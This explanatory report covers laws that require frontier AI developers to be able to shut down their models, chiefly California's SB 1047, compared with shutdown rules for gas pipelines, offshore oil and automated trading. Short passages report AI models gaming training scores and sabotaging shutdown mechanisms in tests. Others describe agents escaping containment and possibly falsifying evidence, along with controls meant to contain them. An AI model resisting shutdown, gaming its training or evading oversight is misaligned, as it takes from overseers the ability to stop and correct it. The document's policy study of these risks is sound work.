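# Laws requiring frontier AI developers to be able to shut down their models

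## What it means to shut down a frontier AI model

Under a shutdown requirement, a company that builds a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time, must by law be able to switch it off. The best-known shutdown requirements are proposals. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Both bills address two kinds of emergency. In the first, a person uses a model to do great harm, for instance in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In the second, which specialists call loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its developer or operator did not intend, and nobody can readily correct it.

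A factory may well have a single lever that serves as a "kill switch," but for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality," Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). This is partly because a model is a body of data that many machines in many places can run at once.

### Weights, training and inference

An AI model is stored as numbers called weights. To train the model, its developer runs enormous amounts of text and other material through it while software gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough computers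 can then run these "open-weight" models without asking the developer.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, yet a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Training also routinely produces multiple copies, because the developer spreads the weights over many chips and saves snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way. Barnett concludes that governments can restrain training far more easily than the use of a finished model. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours such restraint, but the difference in hardware does not depend on that view.

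Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. An agent has two parts, the model and an ordinary computer program that carries out the model's requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous systems, gives the example of asking a model to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the program, which holds the passwords and digital keys for the email account, sends the email. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers, and stopping either one leaves the other running.

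### Six acts that go by the name of shutdown

Halting a training run is the simplest kind of shutdown to carry out. The developer stops the computation, loses any progress since the last checkpoint, and can resume from that checkpoint or an earlier one. Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding that the model was gaming its training scores, and disclosed this only in August, as Perez records. Halting training does not affect versions already in use. A halt may also be only partial. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal activities involving Astra, a model then in development, because they fell short of new security controls, but it continued developing the model.

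Stopping inference means that the servers running the model no longer answer requests. A developer that controls those servers can do this within minutes and reverse it by restarting them. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall. But a sudden loss of power can corrupt the logs that investigators will need. After inference stops, agents' programs on other machines keep running and may still carry out instructions that the model issued earlier.

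A company can also cut off particular users. Suspending an account takes effect quickly, is easy to undo and leaves the model available to everyone else. It works well against a criminal customer but does nothing about a fault in the model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists other measures short of a full shutdown: slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A graduated response uses such steps before shutdown or instead of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, identified four commercial vendors that already had documented but partial procedures for throttling, suspending or retiring a service.

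The quickest way to stop an agent may be to revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys its program uses to act on other systems. This works whatever the model is producing, because the program is conventional software and cannot use a closed account. Issuing new keys restores access. But revoking a credential stops only one program's access to one service. The program may try another tool or route, and the model continues to serve every other agent that calls it. In controlled tests, some models have resisted being shut down, which is a reason to rely on controls the model cannot reach.

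Withdrawing a product takes a model away from all its customers. A company may do this overnight in an emergency, or over months and with notice when it retires an old version. Withdrawal is reversible because the weights survive. Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 under a government order in June 2026 and had it back in service worldwide on July 1. While a product is off the market, the developer can still run the model internally.

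Deleting the weights is the only shutdown measure meant to be permanent. Erasing a file is quick, but finding every copy is slow because training leaves behind checkpoints and duplicates. Even after the files are deleted, a server that has already loaded the weights into memory will keep running the model until someone stops it. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, because a developer could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove it to a suspicious government. Deletion also destroys evidence. The House bill would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the weights and the data recorded about the system's operation.

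None of these acts reverses what an agent has already done, a limit Perez calls "the blind spot of stop." The emails it sent have arrived, its payments have gone through, and the records it altered stay altered until someone repairs them.

A law that requires only the ability to "shut down" a model leaves much unspecified. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for not making clear who would initiate a shutdown, what would be shut off, or when it would be justified. The House bill partly addresses this by treating stopping inference, ending user access, suspending accounts and shutting down as separate capabilities, but it does not define "shutting down".

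### One model in six places

A worked example makes it easier to see who can do what. Suppose that a developer has a successful model on the market and is training the next version. The training run is one thing that someone might want to stop. Five copies of the current model are also running:

- on the developer's own servers, for people who use its app;
- on machines that the developer rents from a cloud provider, a company that hires out computers;
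- on the platform of another company, which resells access to its own customers;
- on hardware that belongs to a large customer, inside that customer's own network;
- on the computers of a thief who has stolen the weights.

| What is running | Who can stop it | What limits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for the next version | The developer; also the cloud provider, if the chips are rented | Very little |
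| Copy on the developer's own servers | The developer | Very little, though agents' programs elsewhere keep running |
| Copy on a rented cloud | The developer; also the cloud provider, by cutting off the machines | It depends on the provider's systems to carry out its commands |
| Copy on a reseller's platform | The platform's operator | It may need the operator's help, on terms set by their contract |
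| Copy on a customer's hardware | The customer | It may have no access and no view of what the model is doing |
| Stolen copy | The thief, or an authority that finds the machines | It may not know where the copy is, or that it exists |

The developer's power to shut down a model shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, and in the middle rows it depends on contracts as much as on engineering. For example, Google sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Vertex AI platform. According to *Beyond Training*, a special addendum to Google's terms sets out consent and revocation procedures for the most capable Claude models. Stopping a model on such a platform involves both companies, and how quickly it happens will depend on what they agreed beforehand and whether the right people can be reached.

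For the copy on a customer's hardware, the nearest real case comes from the US military. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Defense Department has deployed Claude, the company has no access to it and no kill switch, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. This statement deserves some caution, because Anthropic had a strong interest in showing how little it could interfere. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk on the ground that it was interfering in how the military used its technology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Still, one would expect such an arrangement on a closed network, since a customer with secrets to protect will not want a supplier to be able to access its systems and turn things off.

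A stolen copy is the hardest to stop, because a thief needs only a small cluster of chips to run it and no rule requires anyone to disclose a cluster that small. Barnett writes that if only a few people hold the weights, the authorities might catch them before the copy spreads, but would struggle to verify that nobody had passed it on. A developer that releases a model's weights openly chooses to put itself in the same position, except that many people run the copies and they have them legally.

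SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the requirement did not cover copies of released weights held by other people. In the example, a full shutdown would stop the training run, the copy on the developer's servers and the copy on the rented cloud. It would not cover the stolen copy, or the customer's copy if the developer had no access to it. Whether it covered the reseller's copy would depend on what "controlled" means. Limiting the duty to what the developer controls is sensible, but it means that a developer could comply in full while its model kept running elsewhere.

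The measures needed depend on the emergency. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its operator noticing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal, but stopping the agent may require different companies to take several broader measures at once. Broader measures cause more disruption for people who have nothing to do with the incident. In Hall's article, Vermeer says that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen up to September 2026, but that a global stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do."

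### Who must be able to stop, who may order it and who leads

Debates about kill switches often confuse two legal ideas. A shutdown duty requires a firm to be able to stop its model, while a shutdown order power lets a public authority tell the firm to stop it. The House bill contains both, in separate subsections. It would require large developers to maintain the technical means of shutdown, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after determining that a serious incident had occurred. A law could also contain only one of the two. The firm would then decide for itself whether to shut down its model if the law contained only the duty, and an official might order a shutdown that the firm had no means of carrying out if it contained only the order power.

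*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop it. A shutdown duty mainly provides technical control, and firms would still have reasons to delay. A company that switches off its main product loses revenue and falls behind competitors, and the alarm may turn out to be false. Vermeer doubts that firms would use a shutdown switch even if it were trivial to build.

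A shutdown can also fail to stop an attack if the people responding don't know where the model is running. Suppose agents running on the stolen copy break into a hospital's network, and the hospital's security staff notice strange traffic and disconnect the affected machines. The staff are the first responder, the party that detects an incident and acts on it. In AI incidents this will usually be a private firm or institution, because these own the systems under attack. The staff cannot tell whether the intruder is a stolen model, a customer's agent on the reseller's platform or a test gone wrong at the developer. If they guess that the developer is at fault and persuade it to switch off all its servers, millions of people will lose a service and the attack will continue, because the stolen copy is running elsewhere.

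Somebody has to work out where the activity comes from, choose the least disruptive measure that will end it, reach whoever controls that measure and check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues list these as questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to answer. Somebody also has to warn other hospitals and look after services that fail when a model they rely on is shut down. A lead responder is a public body with authority to direct everyone involved and responsibility for the whole response. The power to order one company to stop one model is useful, but it does not make an official the lead responder. The United States had no obvious lead responder in 2026. A presidential order that June gave AI security tasks to five senior officials but, as Perez points out, named none of them as the lead.

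Shutdown duties are attractive partly because they seem to reduce the need for a public body that leads the response when something goes wrong. The argument is that if every developer can stop its own model, the state need only require that ability and perhaps keep the right to order its use. This argument is strong for the training run and the copy on the developer's own servers, since no agency could act faster than the company that controls them. It is much weaker for a customer's copy or a stolen one. For each law and incident, the question is therefore whether a duty on private firms to be able to stop their models can replace that public body.

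## Shutdown duties and public command in older industries

Before anyone proposed a kill switch for AI, lawmakers had to decide who should shut down a burning gas main, a runaway oil well or a trading program that was buying shares by mistake. In each case, a private firm owned the equipment and understood it best, but its failure could harm people outside the firm. Rules in all three industries now require the firm to have some way to shut its equipment down. The rules differ on who may order a shutdown, who commands the rest of the response and who permits a restart.

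### Gas pipelines

At 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline ruptured under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, 51 went to hospital and 38 homes burned down, according to *Pipeline Safety* (2022), a rule from the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). The first emergency call came within a minute. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had to send people to close the valves by hand, and it dispatched a crew at 6:45, according to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), in its *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*. The crew reached the first valve at 7:20, five minutes before the company confirmed that one of its transmission lines had failed. The crew isolated the break at 7:46, 95 minutes after the rupture.

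The city's fire department had meanwhile set up an incident command and kept the fire from spreading, but it could not put the fire out while the pipeline was still feeding it. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Accident Report* judged the city's response prompt and PG&E's "excessively long", and found that PG&E's emergency procedures put no single person in charge. San Bruno is good evidence for a shutdown duty because competent public command could not make up for PG&E's delay in closing its valves.

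Experts disagreed about how much automatic or remote-control valves would have helped. A memo discussed at the NTSB's hearings relied on industry research that found most of the damage from a rupture occurs in the first 30 seconds. But PG&E officials testified that a remote-control valve could have stopped the gas in 20 minutes, according to LAist. The NTSB concluded that the lack of automatic or remote-control valves had made the accident worse.

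Remote-control valves do little to limit a spill if the operator doesn't know its pipeline has ruptured. In July 2010, an Enbridge pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, released about 800,000 gallons of crude oil. Enbridge used the line's remote-control valves as soon as it confirmed the rupture, but that was 18 hours after the first alarms. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, considered the valves "essentially useless" because of the delay.

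The 2022 rule addresses both failures. Operators of most new large pipelines must install valves that close automatically or by remote control, or something equally effective. They must close these valves as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule also lists signs that an operator must treat as notice of a possible rupture, such as an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10 percent within 15 minutes. The operator must then contact the local 9-1-1 centre immediately, without waiting to confirm the rupture. An operator may leave a valve open if closing it would endanger the public, but only if it has agreed this beforehand with local emergency responders and notified PHMSA.

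The 30 minutes run from when the operator identifies the rupture, which may be long after the pipe breaks. PG&E isolated the San Bruno line 21 minutes after confirming the rupture. It would have met the limit if the 30 minutes had run from that confirmation, even though the fire burned for an hour and a half. The rule requires operators to identify ruptures as soon as practicable but sets no deadline for doing so. A time limit for shutting down an AI model would have the same weakness, since a developer may need far longer to recognise an incident than to stop its servers.

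The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) explains that operators must meet the 30-minute standard, but only on new pipe and long stretches of replaced pipe. On existing lines like the one at San Bruno, which dated from about 1956, operators still decide which valves to fit based on their own risk analyses. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed giving operators 90 days instead of 14 to get the new valves working once a pipe is in service, and estimated the savings at $20,877 a year.

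Officials at PHMSA can also suspend or restrict the use of a hazardous pipeline, and may do so before holding a hearing if delay would be likely to cause serious harm. Since 2016 the agency has also been able to issue emergency orders to many operators at once, for example after discovering a flaw in pipe that several companies use. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019), an emergency order may go no further than the danger requires. If an operator asks for a review, the order lapses after 30 days unless the agency has decided the matter or finds that the danger persists. These powers are more useful for preventing future accidents than for stopping one already under way. They would hardly have closed the San Bruno valves sooner, because no official in Washington could have known more than PG&E's own control room.

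The CPUC decided when PG&E could restore normal pressure in its gas lines. According to a CPUC decision, the commission ordered lower pressure in the ruptured line and in similar ones, and PG&E warned that customers might lose gas that winter unless three of the lines returned to normal pressure. The company wanted the commission's executive director to be able to approve pressure increases alone. The commission refused in September 2011 and set up expedited hearings instead, according to a CPUC (2011) press release. That December, it lifted the restrictions on the three lines and set a new maximum pressure after verifying that PG&E had taken specific safety precautions.

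### Offshore oil

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, gives a public official a much larger role. Companies that handle oil must plan for the worst spill they could cause and arrange crews and equipment in advance. The polluter (the "responsible party") pays for the clean-up. A federal on-scene coordinator, who at sea is a Coast Guard officer, directs the response and comes closer to being a lead responder than almost any other official in any field. In the most serious spills, the coordinator has authority over the company, the states and other federal agencies.

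This arrangement faced its hardest test after April 20, 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. The well had a shutoff device, a stack of valves on the seabed called a blowout preventer. Early attempts to activate it failed, and within a day BP was discussing a relief well, as Snow reported in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. A relief well plugs the first well from below and takes months to drill.

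The government appointed the commandant of the Coast Guard as National Incident Commander, the first time that post had been used. According to the U.S. Coast Guard report on the response, one of the commander's main tasks was to promote "unity of effort" across the government. The commander had ample authority but lacked knowledge and equipment. *Stopping the Spill*, a paper by staff of the presidential Oil Spill Commission, describes the effort to control the well as unprecedented. In a passage quoted in McCoy's *Oil Spill Commission releases two new draft staff working papers* (2010), commission staff wrote that industry was unprepared for a deepwater blowout and that the government was "similarly unprepared to provide meaningful supervision".

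Officials supervised BP from the third floor of its Houston headquarters. Scientists from the national laboratories sat on the 18th floor, and for about the first month they could not attend meetings because they had no formal role in the command structure, according to Deep Sea News' *Oil Spill Commission, working paper #6*. In late May BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the top of the well. Several government scientists later said this probably failed because BP pumped too slowly for the actual flow of oil, which was many times faster than the official estimate, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). The flow stopped only on July 15, when BP closed a newly built cap. Officials at first treated the closure as a test because they feared the trapped pressure would force oil out through the surrounding rock.

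Commission staff credited both BP and the government with improving quickly. BP designed and built new containment equipment within months, while the government learned to oversee it. The staff also wanted companies to plan in detail for stopping a blowout and officials to review those plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010). They urged the government to hire more people who understood petroleum engineering. Although the government had full legal authority over the response, it depended on BP for almost everything that could close the well.

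The Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. When the department began approving deepwater wells again, it required companies to show that they had access to equipment for containing a blowout, which had been missing in April.

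### Automated trading

Trading errors can ruin a firm within an hour, so the rules rely heavily on automatic limits and on switches the firm can use at once. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital opened with new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held old code, which incoming orders activated. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the old code to run on those too.

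A rule the Commission adopted in 2010 already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceeded preset financial limits or were clearly erroneous. Brokers had to control these checks themselves. The checks run before an order leaves the firm, so they don't depend on someone noticing a problem. The Commission found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million.

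Since January 2018, the European Union has also required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Trading venues must have their own kill functionality, which they can use when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders, or after the venue or a national regulator has suspended the firm.

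Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Knight had taken on positions worth billions of dollars by the time it stopped, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Nobody commanded the response the way a Coast Guard officer does in an oil spill. Knight raised money to survive, the exchange ruled on disputed trades and the regulator investigated. A firm can generally resume trading when it thinks its systems are ready, unless a venue or regulator has suspended it.

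### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a chemical plant can hurt people, which cancelling a share order rarely does. A plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and Perez explains that a sudden loss of power or a badly timed valve closure can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Trained operators therefore follow written procedures to shut a plant down in a fixed order, with automatic systems as backup. At California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown over a process hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

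The position a machine should default to when it loses power or signal also varies by machine. In many plants, such a loss drives the process to a safe state. The CPUC describes how, before the San Bruno explosion, a power fault at a PG&E terminal cut the signal to a pressure-regulating valve. The valve opened fully, as designed, and the pressure rose. A valve that fails open keeps a city supplied with gas, but it also keeps feeding a pipe that may be too weak for the pressure.

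Stopping one train on a railway endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. On modern carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may decide to carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park in London in 2013, however, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage saw no response to the alarm and climbed out onto the track.

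A stopped train can also start moving again. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. That engine had been supplying the air brakes, so their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure an unattended train.

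Shutting down AI agents requires similar care. Perez argues that stopping an agent cleanly means closing its scheduled tasks and outstanding instructions one by one. An order to stop a widely used model within minutes may leave no time for this.

### How well the comparison fits AI

| | US gas pipelines | US offshore oil | EU automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold the switch | The operator | The operator | The trading firm and each venue |
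| Who may order a stop | Federal or state regulators | The on-scene coordinator for a spill; the Interior Department for drilling | A venue or national regulator, by suspending the firm |
| Who commands the rest of the response | Local emergency services | The on-scene coordinator | Nobody in particular |
| Who permits a restart | The operator, or the regulator if it imposed limits | The Interior Department | The firm, unless it is under suspension |

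Public command is needed more when more of the harm continues after a shutdown, or when there is no working switch. Stopping Knight's orders ended most of the danger, so the market didn't need a public commander. San Bruno needed firefighters for two days after the gas stopped, and Macondo needed a national response for months. A criminal customer of an AI developer resembles the Knight case, while an agent that has broken into other companies' systems is closer to Macondo.

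The most obvious difference with AI is that copies of a model can spread beyond the developer's reach, while a well stays in one place and a pipeline operator knows where its valves are. The trading venues' own switches suggest a partial answer, because they let another party act when the firm cannot. But no single company sees everything an AI agent does, whereas a venue sees every order that reaches it.

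AI hazards are also harder to see. A neighbour could report the San Bruno fire within a minute, whereas an agent's intrusion into a network may look like ordinary traffic. Older industries have hidden hazards too, as Enbridge's 18-hour delay shows. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff blamed a series of alarms on a familiar minor fault, and a toxic release killed four workers. An AI system under suspicion, however, may have produced some of the evidence and may be able to falsify it.

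Perez argues that AI is different because a capable agent can work out how people intend to stop it and act to prevent them, whereas a train is hard to stop only because of its momentum. In one set of experiments, covering 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their task. Perez warns that such tests are artificial. In a benchmark built from ordinary situations, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misconduct, at about 16 percent.

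People have deliberately interfered with industrial safety systems before. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. The usual defence is to keep one safeguard independent of everything else. PG&E's San Bruno line had such a safeguard, a valve that needed no electronic signal. It limited the pressure after the control system failed, but the old pipe still burst. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a cut-off on systems that the agent cannot reach.

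The most troubling difference may be the time available. At Macondo the government had nearly three months to learn enough to supervise BP, while Knight had 45 minutes, and some of its actions in that time increased its losses. An AI emergency could move as fast as the trading failure and leave officials as dependent on a private firm's knowledge as they were in the Gulf. Officials who had to learn the technology during such an emergency would probably act too late.

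## California's SB 1047 and the full-shutdown duty, 2024

Much like the 2022 pipeline rule, SB 1047 required companies to have the means of shutting down in place before they started work, and let them decide when to use it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors were three campaign groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to LegiPlex (2024), a service that tracks legislation. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. By then the legislature had rewritten the definition of a shutdown several times, mainly because of a dispute about copies of a model that its developer cannot reach.

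### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. The developer would estimate the cost itself. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then took on all of a developer's duties for the new model.

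From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would reset the thresholds for the number of computing operations every year. It could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation unless the legislature amended them.

These thresholds were high for 2024. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would therefore have governed the next generation of models but no existing product.

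The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", whether they came from people misusing a model or from loss of control over it. The term covered mass casualties caused by the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

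### What a developer had to do

The final text defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or "covered model derivative" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. Ending their operation did not require deleting any weights.

The bill required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The timing matters because it is harder to add a way of stopping everything once a company has built its systems, signed contracts and acquired millions of customers. The duty therefore also applied during training, when a model may be dangerous but nobody outside the company knows it exists.

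Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It had to publish the protocol but could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The state's Attorney General could ask to see the whole document. Named senior staff would be responsible for compliance, and a senior executive would sign a statement about it each year. From 2026 an outside auditor would examine compliance annually, which would presumably have meant checking whether the shutdown capability existed and worked.

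Two provisions of the bill came close to requiring developers to shut a model down, though the bill never said so outright. The first required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", so a company that had promised to stop in certain circumstances and then carried on would have broken the law. The second barred a developer from using a model commercially, or making it available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company that discovered such a risk after release would probably have had to fix the model or withdraw it.

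When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. As with the chemical plant, a hospital or a power company that relies on a model may suffer more from a sudden stop than from the original fault. But a developer may know little about what its customers have built on its model. SB 1047 left the developer to weigh the disruption alone and, unlike the pipeline rule, did not require it to agree on any exceptions with emergency responders beforehand.

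### What the state could do in an emergency

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it gave no public body the power to order a shutdown outside a lawsuit. The Attorney General could file a civil lawsuit against a developer that had violated the bill and ask the court for an injunction, a binding order to do something or to stop doing it. The court could also award damages and grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, which seems broad enough to include a full shutdown.

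Earlier versions of the bill explicitly allowed courts to order "the full shutdown of a covered model". Under the April 16 text, a court could also order the deletion of the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the June 5 version, a court could not order deletion until 2026, and before then it could order a full shutdown only if the model posed an imminent threat. The final text mentioned neither remedy, but it no longer tied injunctions to harm or imminent danger, so the Attorney General could have sought one earlier.

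Penalties did depend on harm. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. A company with a popular product might lose more than $10 million by switching it off, so the prospect of damages and an injunction probably mattered more than the fine.

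An injunction is also slow to obtain in a fast-moving emergency. The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. The Attorney General might therefore not hear of an AI failure as fast as Knight Capital's until long after it was over. The bill also let employees go to the Attorney General directly and barred their employer from punishing them for it. Courts can act within hours in urgent cases, but the state would still need enough evidence to show a judge that the developer was violating the law, and the developer would hold most of that evidence.

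The final bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would approve regulations on thresholds and audits and guidance on preventing critical harms, but would have no role in an emergency.

The April and June versions of the bill would have created an office with such a role, the Frontier Model Division. It would have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and on what the governor could order once one had been proclaimed. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one. The division would only have advised and prepared, unlike a lead responder such as the Coast Guard's on-scene coordinator, but it would have made someone in state government responsible for planning for an AI emergency. In August the legislature removed the division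 and gave much of its oversight work to the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency, but it did not reassign the emergency planning. The governor's general emergency powers did not change.

### How the definition of shutdown changed

At first, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty and most of the bill's other requirements by certifying to the state that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in a model before training it. Early drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and later ones a "limited duty exemption".

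For models without the exemption, however, the early duty was very broad. The April 16 text defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation. The text did not limit "a person" to the developer, though one could argue that it meant the developer, since the developer would carry out the shutdown. Read broadly, the definition required a company that had published its model's weights to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, which no company could do.

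The June 5 version limited the definition of "full shutdown" to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, a very large set of connected machines suitable for training AI. It also excluded any model to which someone had access under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" by the licensor nor separately negotiated by the parties. This was a roundabout way to describe the standard licence that accompanies published model weights. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, with good reason, that the exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

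The Assembly's privacy committee then replaced the definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee's staff explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, so every covered model would need a shutdown capability. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing on June 18, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a California news organisation.

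The June wording still had two flaws. "Any of the following" suggested that stopping one of the three things would count as a full shutdown. The wording also limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, but put no such limit on "a covered model". That phrase probably meant only the developer's original, since even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, but a cautious company could have read it more broadly. The text that passed in August used "all" instead of "any" and applied the limit to both models and derivatives. The provision on critical infrastructure was also added after June.

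The worked example from the first section shows how much difference these changes made. The last row of the table adds a copy of openly published weights.

| What is running | April 16 text | June 5 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Unclear, since the definition mentioned only a model's "operation" | Unclear, for the same reason | Covered |
| Copy on the developer's own servers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
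| Copy on a rented cloud | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Copy on a reseller's platform | Covered, if "a person" meant anyone | Covered, if the reseller operates a computing cluster | Depends on whether the developer "controls" it |
| Copy on a customer's hardware | Covered, if "a person" meant anyone | Covered only if the customer operates a computing cluster | Not covered, unless the developer kept control of it |
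| Stolen copy | Covered, if "a person" meant anyone | Covered only if it runs on a cluster operator's machines | Not covered |
| Openly published weights | Covered, if "a person" meant anyone | Not covered, under a standard licence | Not covered, once others hold the copy |

The intermediate June 5 text would have covered a stolen copy running on machines the thief rented from a large cloud company. The developer could hardly have stopped that copy, but the cloud company might have. The final bill instead put a separate shutdown duty on cluster operators.

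Much in the final text depended on the word "controlled", which the bill did not define. It was unclear whether a court would have treated a contractual right to withdraw a model from a reseller's platform as control. This uncertainty gave developers an odd incentive to sign away their right to interfere with a reseller's copy, since doing so would have strengthened the argument that the copy was outside their duty.

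If the customer was the US government, its copy could also have been exempt from the shutdown duty, because the bill's requirements for developers did not apply to a product where they would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract. A contract that barred the developer from accessing a model on a military network could therefore have overridden the duty, even if the developer would otherwise have controlled the copy.

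For the stolen copy, the bill relied on prevention and reporting. Developers had to protect their weights against sophisticated thieves and report certain incidents within 72 hours, including any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. This might have helped the hospital in the first section's example somewhat, but the report went to the Attorney General, who had no duty to warn hospitals and no team to look for the machines.

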